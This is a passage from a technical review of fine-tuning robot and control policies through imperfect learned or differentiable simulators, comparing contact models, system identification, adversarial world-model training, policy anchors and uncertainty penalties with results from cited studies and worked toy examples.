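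The main comparison used Half-cheetah, a simulated two-legged runner. Boney and colleagues trained three models for 300 episodes each and tested four ways of planning with them. The sampling planner was CEM, the method from the maze and door experiments, and the gradient planner used Adam, a standard neural-network optimiser.

| Planner | Average return in MuJoCo | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
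| Sampling | 10,955 | 2,865 |
| Sampling with penalty | 12,967 | 3,216 |
| Gradients | failed | – |
| Gradients with penalty | 12,796 | 2,716 |

Without a penalty, the gradient planner failed completely because its actions drove the simulated runner into unstable states. Each model was an ensemble of several networks, but averaging over them was not enough to prevent this. With the penalty, the gradient planner did as well as the penalised sampler. Both scored about 2,000 points higher than plain sampling, which is less than the spread between runs, so the clearer result is that the penalty kept the gradient planner from failing.

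The penalty makes unfamiliar trajectories expensive. Boney and colleagues trained a second network g, a denoising autoencoder, to remove random noise from short stretches of recorded states and actions. For a planned stretch x, they subtracted a multiple of

‖g(x) − x‖²

from the predicted return. If x resembles the recordings, g leaves it almost unchanged and the penalty is small. If x is unusual, g moves it towards familiar behaviour and the penalty is large. In theory, a perfect denoiser shifts x in the direction in which such data become more common, by

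σ² ∇ log p(x),

where σ is the size of the noise and p is the density of the noisy training data. The denoiser can of course be wrong too. Boney and colleagues argue that planning won't exploit its errors because it learns this direction explicitly, and their results are consistent with that, but they are not a proof.

Neither planner exploited model errors on cart-pole, where the planner controls a single force and the model became accurate after a few episodes. Half-cheetah has more joints to control, so a plan can leave the training data in more directions. Replanning after every action made exploitation worse, because each new plan started from the last one and the optimiser in effect took many more steps.

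### Gradients across executed movements

Boney and colleagues' planner failed because its model was wrong about unfamiliar actions. Yadav, Bohn and Meisen (2026) propose in *Rectify, Don't Regret* that in training for driving, the gradient itself may create a different shortcut. They trained transformers to predict a car's path over the next six seconds. During training, the car follows the first part of the predicted path, the transformer predicts again from the new position, and the cycle repeats. The loss compares every prediction with the recorded drive.

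These transformers read a history and output a sequence of positions, so they are close to sequence-model policies. The simulator is very simple. The car goes exactly where the model predicts, and other road users repeat their recorded movements whatever the car does. Recorded drives served as the real-world reference, and no physical car ran the model.

The researchers compared two versions of this training. One let gradients from a later prediction's loss flow back through the executed movement to the earlier prediction, and the other treated the car's new position as a constant. They trained models that replanned every 1.5, 2 or 3 seconds and tested them at replanning intervals from 0.5 to 6 seconds.

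Every model trained with the gradient had its lowest collision rate at the replanning interval used in its training, a pattern Yadav and colleagues call *frequency coupling*. Models trained without the gradient also worked well at shorter intervals than they had trained with. A controller with frequency coupling may perform well in the simulator and then get worse when an engineer changes how often it runs.

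Their explanation is that the gradient changes an earlier prediction to make the next one easier. An invented example shows how. Suppose that the recorded car is at position 1 when the model replans, but that the model happens to predict best from 0.8. If x is the position reached by the first prediction, the combined loss might be

(x − 1)² + (x − 0.8)².

The loss is lowest at x = 0.9, so training moves the first prediction away from the recorded path. If the gradient stops at the new position, only the first term of the loss affects the first prediction, which stays at 1. Training must then adapt the second prediction to wherever the car is. A shift fitted to replanning after two seconds may be useless or harmful if the car replans after half a second.

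This mechanism is a hypothesis. The experiment measured collision rates, with three random seeds per version, but did not directly test whether earlier predictions shifted in this way. The case also differs from the excess-grip example, because no measurement of a real car contradicted the simulated motion. The gradient appears to have exploited the timing of the training loop.

Yadav and colleagues also compared the version without the gradient to ordinary imitation. Replanning every half second, it reduced collisions from 3.95 to 3.08 per cent on one set of recorded drives, from 4.46 to 2.92 per cent on a second and from 2.84 to 2.35 per cent on a third. These gains reflect the value of training on the model's own rollouts, which ordinary imitation doesn't do, rather than the benefit of cutting the gradient.

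Cutting the gradient between physical states may not suit other machines. It stalled training in the quadrotor experiments of Li, Huang and Duan, probably because of what the network outputs. The driving model outputs positions, which the loss can compare with the recording immediately. A quadrotor's commands affect its position mainly through later states, so without that gradient the policy receives little useful information.

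### A real humanoid that improved

*HumanoidNDM* (2026) reports the closest case to fine-tuning by gradients on a real machine. Researchers first trained a policy with PPO in an ordinary simulator to make a Unitree G1 humanoid copy a given motion. They then changed the robot, for example by strapping a 1.5-kilogram weight to each calf or using a damaged arm motor. They fitted a learned model to data from the altered robot and fine-tuned the policy by gradients through that model.

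The learned model is a transformer that takes the last ten steps as input. The policy takes the current sensor values, its previous action and the upcoming part of the target motion, so it isn't a sequence-model policy in the full sense. Otherwise the experiment has the main features of the case this report covers: a pretrained policy, gradients through an imperfect model and tests on hardware.

Fine-tuning alternated between collecting data on the robot and updating the model and policy on a computer. In each round, the robot performed the motion with the latest policy, which took about ten seconds including the return to its starting position. The updates then took about three seconds. For each policy update, the computer started from a short stretch of recorded robot states, simulated 128 further steps (about 2.6 seconds of motion) in the model and backpropagated the tracking error through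 those steps. Two hundred rounds fitted into an hour.

The fine-tuned policy performed better than the original on the real robot in all six tasks. Three of the tasks used added weights, and for these the researchers also trained a policy in a simulation that included the exact weights.

| Task and measure | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning | Trained with the weights simulated |
|---|---|---|---|
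| Balancing on one leg, time with the other foot in the air | 0.00 s | 1.90 s | 0.40 s |
| Swinging the arms, greatest height of the loaded hand | 0.98 m | 1.40 m | 1.43 m |
| Capping a pen, closest distance between pen and cap | 3.5 cm | 0.0 cm | 0.0 cm |

The averages come from three trials per task, and the balancing time had a standard deviation of 0.61 seconds. The other tasks involved elastic bands, a bucket of water and the damaged motor, which are harder to describe in a hand-written simulator. The tests show that real behaviour improved, but they don't measure how much of the model's predicted gain was real. The method also assumes that the disturbance stays constant throughout fine-tuning.

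Several features probably kept the policy in accurate parts of the model. Every simulated run began from a state the real robot had reached. The researchers also varied the target motion slightly and slowly during data collection, at no more than one cycle per second, so that the data covered behaviour near the current policy. Adding random noise to the motor commands would have served the same purpose, but it produced over ten times as much joint jitter on the real robot. The score also required the robot to stay close to a known motion, which allowed fewer strange solutions than a reward for speed would have.

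The simulated tests covered five motions, each with an added weight, altered motor control or low friction. Fine-tuning lowered the average error in all 60 comparisons with the original policy, although a few differences were smaller than the variation between trials. On the squat with low friction, for instance, the error in the robot's body-part positions fell only from 2.13 to 2.09.

The researchers also fine-tuned policies with a version of RWM, using PPO inside the learned model. They used 200 trajectories, as many as they gave their own method. This fine-tuning lowered the body-position error in 12 of the 15 settings and raised it in the other three. RWM's approach can therefore work with little data, at least when the policy is already competent and the data come from the task it has to perform. The comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of gradients, because the two methods also differed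 in how they collected data and trained the model.

### Small corrections to a good policy

*Dream-MPC* passes gradients through a learned model to planned actions, as Boney and colleagues did, but starts from plans proposed by a trained policy. At each time step, the policy proposes five plans, each covering three steps. The planner improves each plan with one gradient step, and the agent carries out the first action of the best one. The policy reads an encoding of the current observation, so it isn't a sequence model. The experiments used simulated benchmarks in place of the real world.

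With a strong policy, this raised the average score across 24 tasks by 20.5 per cent compared with a sampling planner that used the same policy and model. It also needed only 15 model evaluations per time step, whereas a typical sampling planner needs 9,216. The small differences between predicted and actual return on the swing-up task, mentioned earlier, therefore come from a method that gives the optimiser very little room to move away from the policy.

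Tests with parts of the method removed show how much it depended on the policy. The table gives average returns for two humanoid tasks.

| Version | Running | Reaching for a point |
|---|---|---|
| Policy alone | 458 | 2,117 |
| Full method | 531 | 4,348 |
| Without the penalty for uncertainty | 524 | 4,239 |
| Starting from random plans | 7 | 842 |

The penalty made little difference in these tasks. Starting from random plans made the results far worse, even with 512 plans and five gradient steps instead of five plans and one step. This shows that the method's success depended on starting near good behaviour. It doesn't prove that the random plans exploited the model, because gradient ascent may simply have become stuck at poor solutions.

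Gradient planning did not always help. In a button-pressing task, the policy alone succeeded in every test, while the full method with gradient planning succeeded in 67 per cent. With a weaker policy on eight control tasks, gradient planning raised the average return from 367 to 433, but the sampling planner reached 657. Longer plans and more gradient steps also sometimes lowered performance. *Dream-MPC* suggests that an inaccurate model may be the cause, especially when plans extend beyond the length used to train it.

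### What separated the failures from the gains

The clearest difference between these studies is where optimisation started and whether the model's data covered the behaviour that followed.

| Experiment | Starting point | Data behind the model | Result outside the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singh, first rebuilt models | New policy | Steady trotting, no falls | Fell in every episode |
| Boney and colleagues, gradients without a penalty | Previous plan | 300 episodes collected with a sampling planner | Failed |
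| *HumanoidNDM* | Competent policy | New data from the current policy in every round | Improved on all six real tasks |
| *Dream-MPC*, strong policy | Competent policy | Data from a planner guided by that policy | Improved on average |

Passing gradients through the model does not distinguish the successful methods from the failed ones. Both successful methods did this, but so did the failed Half-cheetah planner, and Singh's policies failed without it. The number of simulated steps doesn't distinguish them either, since *HumanoidNDM* succeeded with 128 steps at a time and Singh's policies failed after training on 100. A long rollout may be less dangerous if it begins from a real state and follows a familiar motion.

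Penalties had mixed effects. Boney and colleagues' penalty on unfamiliar behaviour made their gradient planner work. A penalty on uncertainty barely affected *Dream-MPC* in the two humanoid tasks, and it led one of Singh's policies to end its episodes immediately. A penalty needs the right scale for the model, and a competent starting policy may reduce the need for one.

These results are not a controlled comparison, because the robots, tasks, scores and optimisers all differ. The successful results come from researchers presenting methods they had developed and tuned themselves. Singh's first rebuilt models, by contrast, were trained on a 2017 laptop with about 0.13 per cent of the data reported for the original. A fairer test would take one pretrained policy and one imperfect model, then vary the starting policy, the new data and the use of gradients separately.

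## Building and correcting the simulator

An engineer can reduce simulator exploitation by correcting the simulator where the policy will use it. For a hand-written simulator, the engineer chooses the equations, fits their constants to recordings of the real machine, and may add a learned correction for the remaining errors. Each step can make the simulator more accurate, but some also make its gradients less useful, and better predictions do not always lead to a better policy.

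### Choosing a contact model

*Learning Quadrupedal Locomotion via Differentiable Simulation* (Schwarke, Klemm and colleagues, 2024) compared three contact models on a simulated four-legged robot. Each model strikes a different balance between accurate physics and useful gradients.

A *soft* model lets the foot sink into the floor, which pushes back like a damped spring:

force = k_p · d − k_d · min(v, 0).

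Here d is the depth of the foot, v is its upward speed, and k_p and k_d are constants that the engineer must tune. Suppose a 50-kilogram robot stands on four feet, each carrying about 123 newtons. With k_p at 10,000 newtons per metre, the feet sink 12 millimetres. A spring ten times as stiff reduces this to 1.2 millimetres, but the simulation then needs shorter time steps to stay stable, and the gradient becomes more erratic.

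A *hard* model calculates the impulse that stops the foot from moving further into the floor. It is more accurate, allows longer time steps and has no stiffness to tune, but the force jumps from zero when the foot touches down. The gradient can also be wrong because the simulator checks for contact only once per time step. Suppose two balls that don't bounce are dropped from heights a millimetre apart, and the simulator detects both landings in the same step. It stops each ball where it is, so they come to rest a millimetre apart, whereas real balls would both stop on the surface. Shorter time steps make the motion more accurate but do not correct this gradient.

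The third model, *analytically smoothed* contact, multiplies the hard-contact impulse by

1 / (1 + e^(−κd)),

where κ sets how sharply the force switches on. At an invented value of κ = 1,000 per metre, a foot one millimetre deep receives 73 per cent of the impulse, and a foot one millimetre above the floor already receives 27 per cent. The gradient therefore contains information about a contact shortly before it happens. Raising κ during training moves the model towards hard contact without making the simulation unstable.

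In simulation, soft contact led to hopping, hard contact led to odd foot placement and some failures, and smoothed contact produced a stable walk. In *DiffSim2Real*, Bagajo, Schwarke and colleagues (2024) then trained a policy with SHAC and smoothed contact and ran it on a real ANYmal D, the robot in Singh's audit. The robot walked, but policies trained with soft contact did not transfer to the hardware. SHAC used less than a tenth as many samples as PPO.

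Even with smoothed contact, SHAC did not find a reasonable walk until the researchers simplified the robot's inertia and lowered its values, which made the simulated body less accurate. They also had to change the reward. Before switching to SHAC, they had checked the simulator by training policies with PPO, and those policies worked in a separate hard-contact simulator. The SHAC-trained robot walked only on flat ground, no better than with policies from established methods, and the researchers call the work a proof of concept. They trained a new policy rather than fine-tuning a pretrained one.

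Another option is to use two simulators. Song, Kim and Scaramuzza (2024), in *Learning Quadruped Locomotion Using Differentiable Simulation*, pass gradients through a simplified rigid-body model while a more accurate, non-differentiable simulator keeps the robot's state realistic.

### Fitting constants to recordings

*System identification* means choosing a simulator's constants, such as masses and damping, so that it reproduces recorded motion. The engineer replays the recorded commands in the simulator, measures how far the simulated motion is from the recorded motion, and adjusts the constants to reduce the difference. A differentiable simulator can compute the gradient of this difference with respect to every constant in one backward pass.

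Collins, Brown and colleagues (2021), in *Follow the Gradient*, made this part of a loop called RealityGrad and tested it on a real Kinova arm with six motors. Each round had four steps:

1. A planner used the simulator's gradients to compute 450 one-second movements between random positions.
2. A small network learned to output the planned motor torques from the arm's current state and its target.
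3. The network controlled the real arm for six seconds while the computer recorded the motion.
4. An optimiser fitted the simulator's constants to the recording, and the next round began with the improved simulator.

The fit minimised

Σ (recorded joint angle − simulated joint angle)² + Σ αᵢ (pᵢ − pᵢ,₀)².

The second sum penalises each constant pᵢ's deviation from its initial value pᵢ,₀, with a weight αᵢ. The 71 constants covered gravity, the mass and inertia of each link, and the damping and command strength of each motor. The optimiser restarted from several sets of constants because a single search could get stuck.

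One round took about 21 minutes on a desktop computer, nearly all of it spent on the fit. In the best of five similar runs, the first fit reduced the distance between the simulated and real paths, summed over all time steps, from 130 to 48 metres. The second policy brought the real arm much closer to its target, but some joints oscillated around the right position or stopped short of it. The arm touched nothing during these runs. The policy learned by imitating plans, so no gradients passed through the simulator to its parameters.

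The fitted constants were not always realistic. In a separate test without the penalty, Collins and colleagues compared a fit limited to plausible values with an unlimited one. Memory limits restricted both fits to 0.2 seconds of an eight-second recording. The unlimited fit matched the short window much better (a residual of 2.7 against 131) and was closer over the full eight seconds (10.3 metres of accumulated error against 14.4). However, it made the links heavier, so the simulated arm struggled to hold itself up. Fitting a different 0.2-second window also produced different constants. Collins and colleagues attribute this mainly to the short window, but they also suggest that unrealistic constants may help a simplified simulator match reality.

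### When the equations are wrong

If a constant is compensating for a wrong equation, it may work only for motion similar to the recording. Suppose a swimming robot moves at speed v and meets a drag force of v². The simulator's equation for drag is cv, where c is a constant to fit. The robot earns 12v for its speed and pays for the power it uses, which is drag times speed:

- real return: 12v − v³
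- simulated return: 12v − cv².

The real return is highest at speed 2, where it is 16. The pretrained policy swims at speed 1 and gets a return of 11. Fitting c to a recording at that speed gives c = 1, which matches the recording perfectly. But with c = 1, the simulated return is highest at speed 6, where it is 36 and the real return is −144.

A second recording, at speed 2, helps only partly. The least-squares fit to both recordings is c = 1.8, which overestimates the drag at speed 1 (1.8 instead of 1) and underestimates it at speed 2 (3.6 instead of 4). The best speed in the simulator falls to 3.3, where the real return is about 3, which is still worse than before fine-tuning. No value of c is right at both speeds, so the engineer has to change the equation or add something to it.

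### Learned corrections

One way to repair a wrong equation is to add a network g that predicts what the physics leaves out:

next state = f(s, a) + g(recent states and actions).

The engineer trains g to predict the difference between the recorded next state and the physical model's prediction. For the swimming robot, g could learn the missing drag at the recorded speeds. But the data don't determine g's output at speed 6, so the optimiser may exploit errors in g there instead of the missing drag.

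Motors are a common place for a learned correction, because a real motor's torque can depend on earlier commands. A learned motor model therefore usually has a memory, and gradients must pass through that memory as well as the physics and the policy. Bagajo and colleagues left such a model out for this reason. They used a standard formula,

torque = k_p · (target angle − current angle) − k_d · joint speed,

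with a torque limit that depends on the joint's speed, and took the constants from system identification. They report that it performed comparably to a learned model in the range their robot used. A simpler model may therefore be the better choice for gradient-based training, provided that it is accurate enough in the range the policy needs.

### Why better predictions can give worse control

The usual loss for a learned simulator averages errors over all the data, but a few transitions may decide whether the policy succeeds. A model that is wrong by 0.01 on every transition has the same mean squared error, 0.0001, as a model that is wrong by 0.1 on one transition in a hundred and exact on the rest. If a robot loses its balance during those transitions, the second model may be far worse for control.

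Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020), in *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, named this problem and showed how severe it can be. They took a learned model of the cart-pole task that worked well for planning, then searched for small changes to its last layer, which held about 1 per cent of the parameters, that would lower the planner's reward without making the predictions less accurate. The changes they found cut the reward from 176 to 98 while slightly improving the model's likelihood on held-out data. In one plotted example, the plans from the original and altered models looked alike except for one peak.

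This was a deliberate attack, so it shows what can happen but not how often. The researchers also compared 1,000 ordinary cart-pole models and found no clear relationship between reward and accuracy across the full range of states. The planner used sampling instead of gradients, and a simulator took the place of the real system. Singh's audit later found a similar mismatch in simulators used to train walking policies.

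Lambert and colleagues gave more weight to data near an expert's path. This helped when data was scarce, but it requires knowing a good path in advance. Performance also fell when the data stayed too close to that path, because the model had no information about small deviations from it.

### Training on worst-case inputs

A simulator can instead be prepared for the optimiser that will use it. *Adversarial world modelling*, the method behind the smoother model that Agrawal and colleagues tested for planning, trains on small changes to the input chosen to make the prediction as bad as possible. Writing f for the model, z for an encoded camera image and a for the action, its objective is

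minimise over f: the average of max ‖f(z + δ_z, a + δ_a) − z′‖²,

where z′ is the encoding of the image that followed, and the maximum is over changes δ_z and δ_a within a set size.

For each recorded transition, the algorithm starts with a small random change to the input and computes the gradient of the prediction error with respect to that change. It moves each component of the change one step in the direction that raises the error, clips the result to the allowed size, and trains the model on the altered input. If the limit for one component is 0.02 and the random start is 0.01, a step of 0.025 gives 0.035, which the algorithm clips to 0.02. This takes about twice as many backward passes as ordinary training.

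The table gives success rates over 50 simulated trials per task, with replanning during each trial.

| Task | Gradient planner, original model | Gradient planner, model retrained on the planner's own rollouts | Gradient planner, adversarial training | Sampling planner, original model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing a T-shaped block | 76% | 76% | 92% | 92% |
| Maze | 68% | 88% | 98% | 92% |
| Passing through a door | 80% | 80% | 96% | 82% |
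| Reaching with a two-joint arm | 42% | not tested | 76% | 66% |

Adversarial training needs only the original recordings, between 1,000 and 18,500 per simulated task, but it adds no new information about the physics. The altered inputs keep the original z′ as their target, even though a different action would lead to a slightly different state. Training on them makes the model less sensitive to small changes, which can remove plans that score well only because of the model's errors. But if every recording comes from a dry floor, the model will not learn how the robot slips on a wet one. Large changes to the encoded image made planning worse. The researchers did not fine-tune a policy or test the planner on a robot.

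### A game between simulator and policy

*Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* treats the problem as a game. One player chooses a policy whose simulated and real returns differ as much as possible, and the other adjusts the simulator to reduce the difference:

minimise over simulators: max over policies |J − Ĵ|.

Searching all policies for the largest difference directly is impractical, so the method looks for prediction errors instead. Its main theorem states that the difference is at most

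γ · L · (the largest discounted total of prediction errors that any policy can collect).

L limits how quickly the simulated return can change with the state. The prediction error at each step is the average distance the predicted next states would have to move to match the real ones. Unlike total variation distance, this measure treats a tiny error in a joint angle as small. If γ is 0.99, L is 2 and the error is at most 0.01 per step, the discounted errors add up to at most 1 and the returns can differ by at most 1.98.

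In the version for policy training, the algorithm repeats three steps:

1. A network called the critic learns to distinguish real next states from predicted ones, and its scores indicate where the simulator is wrong.
2. The simulator's parameters change to reduce the difference that the critic found.
3. A data-collection policy learns to seek out large errors, using the critic's estimate as its reward, and gathers new transitions there.

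For the swimming robot with c = 1, the data-collection policy would learn to swim as fast as it could, because the drag error grows with speed.

The researchers first tested the method on five simulated machines, starting from data with few examples of difficult events such as ground contact. In these difficult regions, the method's prediction error was 1.55 to 2.20 times lower than that of a model trained in the usual way, but on the pendulum its average error was higher (0.076 against 0.055). The usual model used only the initial data, while the new method could obtain more where needed, so some of the improvement may be due to the extra data rather than the game.

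In the second test, new policies were trained entirely inside the finished simulators. In four tasks, including balancing a pole and swinging up a pendulum, these policies earned close to the best possible return in MuJoCo, which stood in for reality. Policies trained in the comparison simulators failed in three of the four. The comparison simulators were trained with an ordinary prediction loss, and their data came from a policy trained to earn reward rather than to find simulator errors. Because both the loss and the data differed, the test does not show which mattered more.

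Each method collected a million steps in MuJoCo. At 50 steps per second, that would take a real robot more than five and a half hours, during which the policy would, by design, steer the robot into situations that the simulator predicts badly, and this could damage it. The first test also sampled transitions from chosen states, such as a leg already in mid-fall, and it often isn't possible to put a real robot in a chosen state. Without data from the states that a new policy visits, the method's guarantee for that policy no longer holds.

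### Choosing constants by real performance

Anand, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Closing the Sim2Real Performance Gap in RL*, give up prediction accuracy as the main goal. They choose the simulator's parameters p to maximise the real return of the policy that results from training in it:

maximise over p: J(φ*(p)),

where φ*(p) denotes the policy's parameters after training. This is a *bi-level* problem, with policy training in the simulator as the inner level and adjustment of the simulator as the outer level. The method can also adjust the simulated reward.

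Retraining the policy for every small change in p would be too slow, so the researchers derive the effect from the simulated policy gradient, g. When training has converged, g is zero. If p changes slightly, φ must change to keep g at zero, which gives

dφ/dp = −(∂g/∂φ)⁻¹ · ∂g/∂p.

Each round trains the policy to convergence in the simulator and uses simulated data to compute this derivative. The policy then runs on the real system to estimate how the real return changes with φ. Multiplying this estimate by the derivative gives the direction in which to change p.

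For the swimming robot at c = 1.8, the policy converges to a speed of 3.33. Raising c lowers that speed at a rate of 1.85 per unit of c, and the real return falls with speed at a rate of 21.3 per unit, so the real return rises with c at a rate of about 39.5. An update with a step size of 0.02 raises c to 2.59 and lowers the trained speed to 2.32, which increases the real return from about 3 to 15.4.

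The best value is c = 3, because the simulator then favours speed 2, the best real speed. However, the simulated drag at that speed is 6 instead of 4, a larger error than with the fit from system identification. This error could mislead an engineer who uses the simulator for another purpose, such as choosing a battery. If several values of p lead to equally good policies, Anand and colleagues propose choosing the one that best fits the recorded data.

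The experiments used a problem with three states and two actions, and a one-dimensional linear system with noise. In runs from five random initial simulators for each, the real return improved until it levelled off, but both "real" systems were themselves simulated. The method needs new real rollouts at every outer step. The matrix ∂g/∂φ is a serious obstacle for large policies because it would have a trillion entries for a policy with a million parameters, although there are approximations that avoid computing it in full. The method also assumes that the policy observes the whole state, so it would need further work before it could be applied to a policy that reads a history because some of the state is hidden.

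### Collecting data and fine-tuning in turn

Whichever method the engineer uses, the recordings have to cover the behaviour that fine-tuning will produce. Lambert and colleagues explain that classical system identification assumes practically unlimited data from the whole range of states and actions. Recordings of a competent policy cover only a small part of that range and may contain no failures, as in Singh's audit. Safety measures can narrow the data further. Collins and colleagues limited the arm's torque and range of movement and shortened its first runs. These precautions are sensible on hardware, but they also keep dangerous motion out of the recordings. An engineer may need to record some failures deliberately, for example by pushing a robot in a safety harness.

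The engineer can't collect all the useful data in advance, because the fine-tuned policy's behaviour is not yet known. In RealityGrad, the constants from the first fit predicted the second policy's motion badly, with an accumulated error of 151 metres. Refitting them to the new recording reduced this to 60 metres. RealityGrad and HumanoidNDM therefore alternate between collecting data and updating the policy. Measuring the simulator's error on each new recording before fitting to it also helps, since the error will look smaller afterwards.

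New data alone may not be enough. Retraining on the planner's own rollouts improved only one of the three tasks Agrawal and colleagues tried. Alternating between refitting the simulator and training the policy can also make the policy oscillate, as in the swimming robot example. If the engineer refits c at the current speed in every round and then trains the policy to convergence, training after the first fit moves the robot from speed 1 to speed 6. Training after the second fit, with c = 6, moves it back to speed 1. The real return then alternates between 11 and −144.

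If the speed can change by at most 0.5 per round, the robot goes from 1 to 1.5, 2 and 2.5, and then alternates between 2.4 and 2.5. Its real return stays between 14.4 and 15, close to the maximum of 16, even though the drag equation is still wrong. Each new recording comes from a speed close to the one the policy uses next, so the fitted constant remains roughly right.

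## Restraining the fine-tuning

One way to restrain the optimiser was to limit how much the swimming robot's speed could change in each round. An engineer can also penalise departures from the pretrained policy or train in many simulators at once. These restraints leave the simulated physics unchanged. They reduce the simulated gain, ideally by removing the part that comes from simulator errors, and the engineer has to decide how much of the gain to give up.

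### Anchoring the policy

An *anchor* is a penalty that grows as the fine-tuned policy moves away from the pretrained one. A frozen copy of the pretrained policy runs on the same simulated histories, and the optimiser maximises

simulated return − λ · (distance from the frozen policy).

In the example where fine-tuning lengthens the robot's push by t, the simulated return was 2t − 0.5t² and the real return 2t − t². With a penalty of λt², the slope of the penalised return is 2 − (1 + 2λ)t, so the optimiser stops at

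t = 2/(1 + 2λ).

| λ | Final t | Simulated return, before the penalty | Real return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 1.43 | 1.84 | 0.82 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 1.11 | 0.89 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.72 | 0.64 |
| 5 | 0.18 | 0.35 | 0.33 |

At λ = 0.5 the policy reaches the real optimum, because the penalty then equals the simulator's error. This value cannot be found from the simulator alone, because the simulated return falls steadily as λ grows. The right λ would be 1 if the simulator left out all of the loss from slipping, and 0 if the simulator were exact.

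λ doesn't have to be exact, since any value between 1/6 and 1.5 gives a real return of at least 0.75. A sensible search starts with a strong anchor and loosens it, testing outside the simulator each time, so that the first policies run on the robot stay close to one that already works.

### Anchors on robot policies

In *DiWA*, Chandra, Nematollahi and colleagues (2025) anchored diffusion policies while fine-tuning them inside a frozen world model. Their simulated robot arm opened drawers, moved sliders and switched lights on and off. They first trained the world model on six hours of unscripted remote control and each policy on 50 demonstrations of its task. They fine-tuned with PPO, so no gradients passed through the world model.

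These policies take 20 denoising steps to produce an action. The anchor adds up how improbable each step is under the frozen policy:

−α Σₖ log π_pre(aᵏ⁻¹ | z, aᵏ),

where z is the encoded state, aᵏ is the action with k denoising steps left, and α sets the strength. Each step draws from a normal distribution with a fixed standard deviation σₖ. On average, the penalty for a step is therefore a constant plus the squared distance between the two policies' predicted means, divided by 2σₖ², so steps with little noise count more. The actions in this term must depend on the parameters in training, or the term has no gradient.

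Without the anchor, the policies often succeeded in the world model but did much worse outside it. At an anchor strength of α = 0.5, they hardly improved on the pretrained policies. Chandra and colleagues settled on 0.05 for five of eight tasks, 0.1 for one and 0.025 for two, so the best strength varied fourfold even with the same robot and world model. With these settings, success rates rose from 36–63 per cent to 74–92 per cent. Errors in the predicted motion may not be the only cause of the failure without an anchor. The reward came from a learned classifier, and about 11 per cent of the successes it reported on validation data were false.

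DiWA repeated the procedure for three tasks on a real Franka arm, using a world model trained on four hours of recordings from that arm. Fine-tuning in the world model substantially raised the success rate on the real arm, measured over 20 trials per task for each of three random seeds. This is rare hardware evidence for an anchored sequence-model policy, but it doesn't show how well an anchor restrains fine-tuning by gradients through the simulator.

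*QF3* (Kim, Yi and colleagues, 2026) adds a penalty that keeps a *flow policy* close to its pretrained version. A flow policy turns random noise into an action by following a learned velocity v. The penalty is λ‖v − v_pre‖², where v_pre is the pretrained policy's velocity, and λ was 1 in the paper's largest fine-tuning experiment. That experiment fine-tuned a policy that reads camera images and outputs 30 actions at a time, training it to put bottles in a bin and plates in a rack. The gradients came from a *critic*, a network that predicts the return of an action, and did not pass through the physics.

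The anchor alone did not keep training stable. Without a second restraint, the success rate collapsed early in training before it recovered. One likely reason is that a squared penalty has almost no slope near the pretrained policy, so a large gradient from the critic can easily outweigh it.

The second restraint, a clip, discards the critic's gradient for any component of the action where the policy's velocity differs by more than α from the velocity that leads to an action already tried. If the flow is 60 per cent complete and α is 0.5, the critic only has to judge actions within 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 of the one tried. With the clip, success on the bottle task rose from 91 to 95 per cent, and successful runs took 22 per cent less time. Kim and colleagues tested these fine-tuned policies in the same simulator used for training, so the results show more stable training but not protection from errors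 in the simulator's physics.

PPO also clips, but it compares each new policy with the one just before the update. Many small updates can therefore add up to a large change, which only a comparison with the frozen policy would limit. Some engineers train only part of the network. Chandra and colleagues froze the first ten denoising steps, and Kim and colleagues trained 229,000 parameters added to a 44-million-parameter action network. Training fewer parameters reduces the number of directions in which the optimiser can move, but it doesn't limit the distance it can move in the remaining directions.

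### What an anchor misses

A small change in every action can take the robot far from familiar states. Suppose the fine-tuned policy turns a walking robot half a degree further at every step. No single action is unusual, but after 100 steps, or two seconds, the robot faces 50 degrees away from its old heading. If the policy's turning commands have a standard deviation of 2 degrees, the KL divergence is only 0.5²/(2 × 2²) = 0.03 per step, but 3.1 over the run. An anchor should therefore sum the divergence along a rollout, because the per-step average would make this change look negligible.

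*Inference Time Policy Optimization for Offline RL with Differentiable World Models* (Deb, Wright and Banerjee, 2026) distinguishes limits on a policy's actions from limits on its *occupancy* (its visit counts). An occupancy limit would register the change in heading. But if an engineer measures occupancy in the simulator, the limit applies only to simulated visits, which may look ordinary while the real robot slides somewhere else. The penalty on unfamiliar trajectories that Boney and colleagues used has the same strength and weakness.

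The frozen policy can also output arbitrary actions in states that its training data did not cover, and the anchor then pulls the new policy towards those actions.

A KL penalty can fail to prevent exploitation when the simulator makes rare but enormous errors. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies KL penalties for language models when the reward has *heavy-tailed* errors, meaning that their probability falls so slowly with size that extreme values matter. It proves that, with such errors, a policy can raise its expected reward without limit while its KL divergence from the original policy stays as small as desired and its true performance does not improve.

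Suppose that under the pretrained policy, the simulator overestimates a run's return by more than x with probability 1/x², and that fine-tuning raises this probability to 1/√x.

| Error sought, x | Probability before | Probability after | Increase in average error | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.00000001 | 0.01 | more than 100 | 0.13 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.000000000001 | 0.001 | more than 1,000 | 0.02 |

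A policy that seeks the larger error gains more simulated return and incurs a smaller penalty. If the errors were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, the same divergences would allow the average error to rise by at most 0.51 and 0.20.

Kwa and colleagues found that the language reward models they tested were consistent with light-tailed errors, so their theorem is a warning about a possible failure. A physics simulator could have heavier tails, for example if a foot that sinks too far into a stiff floor shoots out at an unrealistic speed. Capping the reward per step at what the real machine could plausibly earn keeps these errors from growing without limit. The cap is easy to add, but the reward is flat above it, so the optimiser gets no gradient from the reward at any step that exceeds it.

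### Penalising uncertain predictions

An anchor penalises change whether or not the simulator is wrong about the new behaviour. An uncertainty penalty instead tries to estimate where the simulator is wrong. The engineer trains several world models on the same recordings, each from a different random start. They tend to agree where data is plentiful and to disagree where it is scarce. The reward then becomes

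r(s, a) − λ · u(s, a),

where u measures the uncertainty of the prediction.

Two well-known versions, both from 2020, were designed for learning from a fixed dataset. *MOPO* (Yu et al.) subtracts a continuous penalty from the reward, in practice based on the largest standard deviation that any of the models predicts for the next state. *MOReL* (Kidambi et al.) ends the simulated run with a low reward when two models' predictions differ by more than a threshold. A threshold gives no useful first-order gradient, for the same reason as in the thrown-ball example, so MOPO's penalty is better suited to optimisation through a differentiable simulator.

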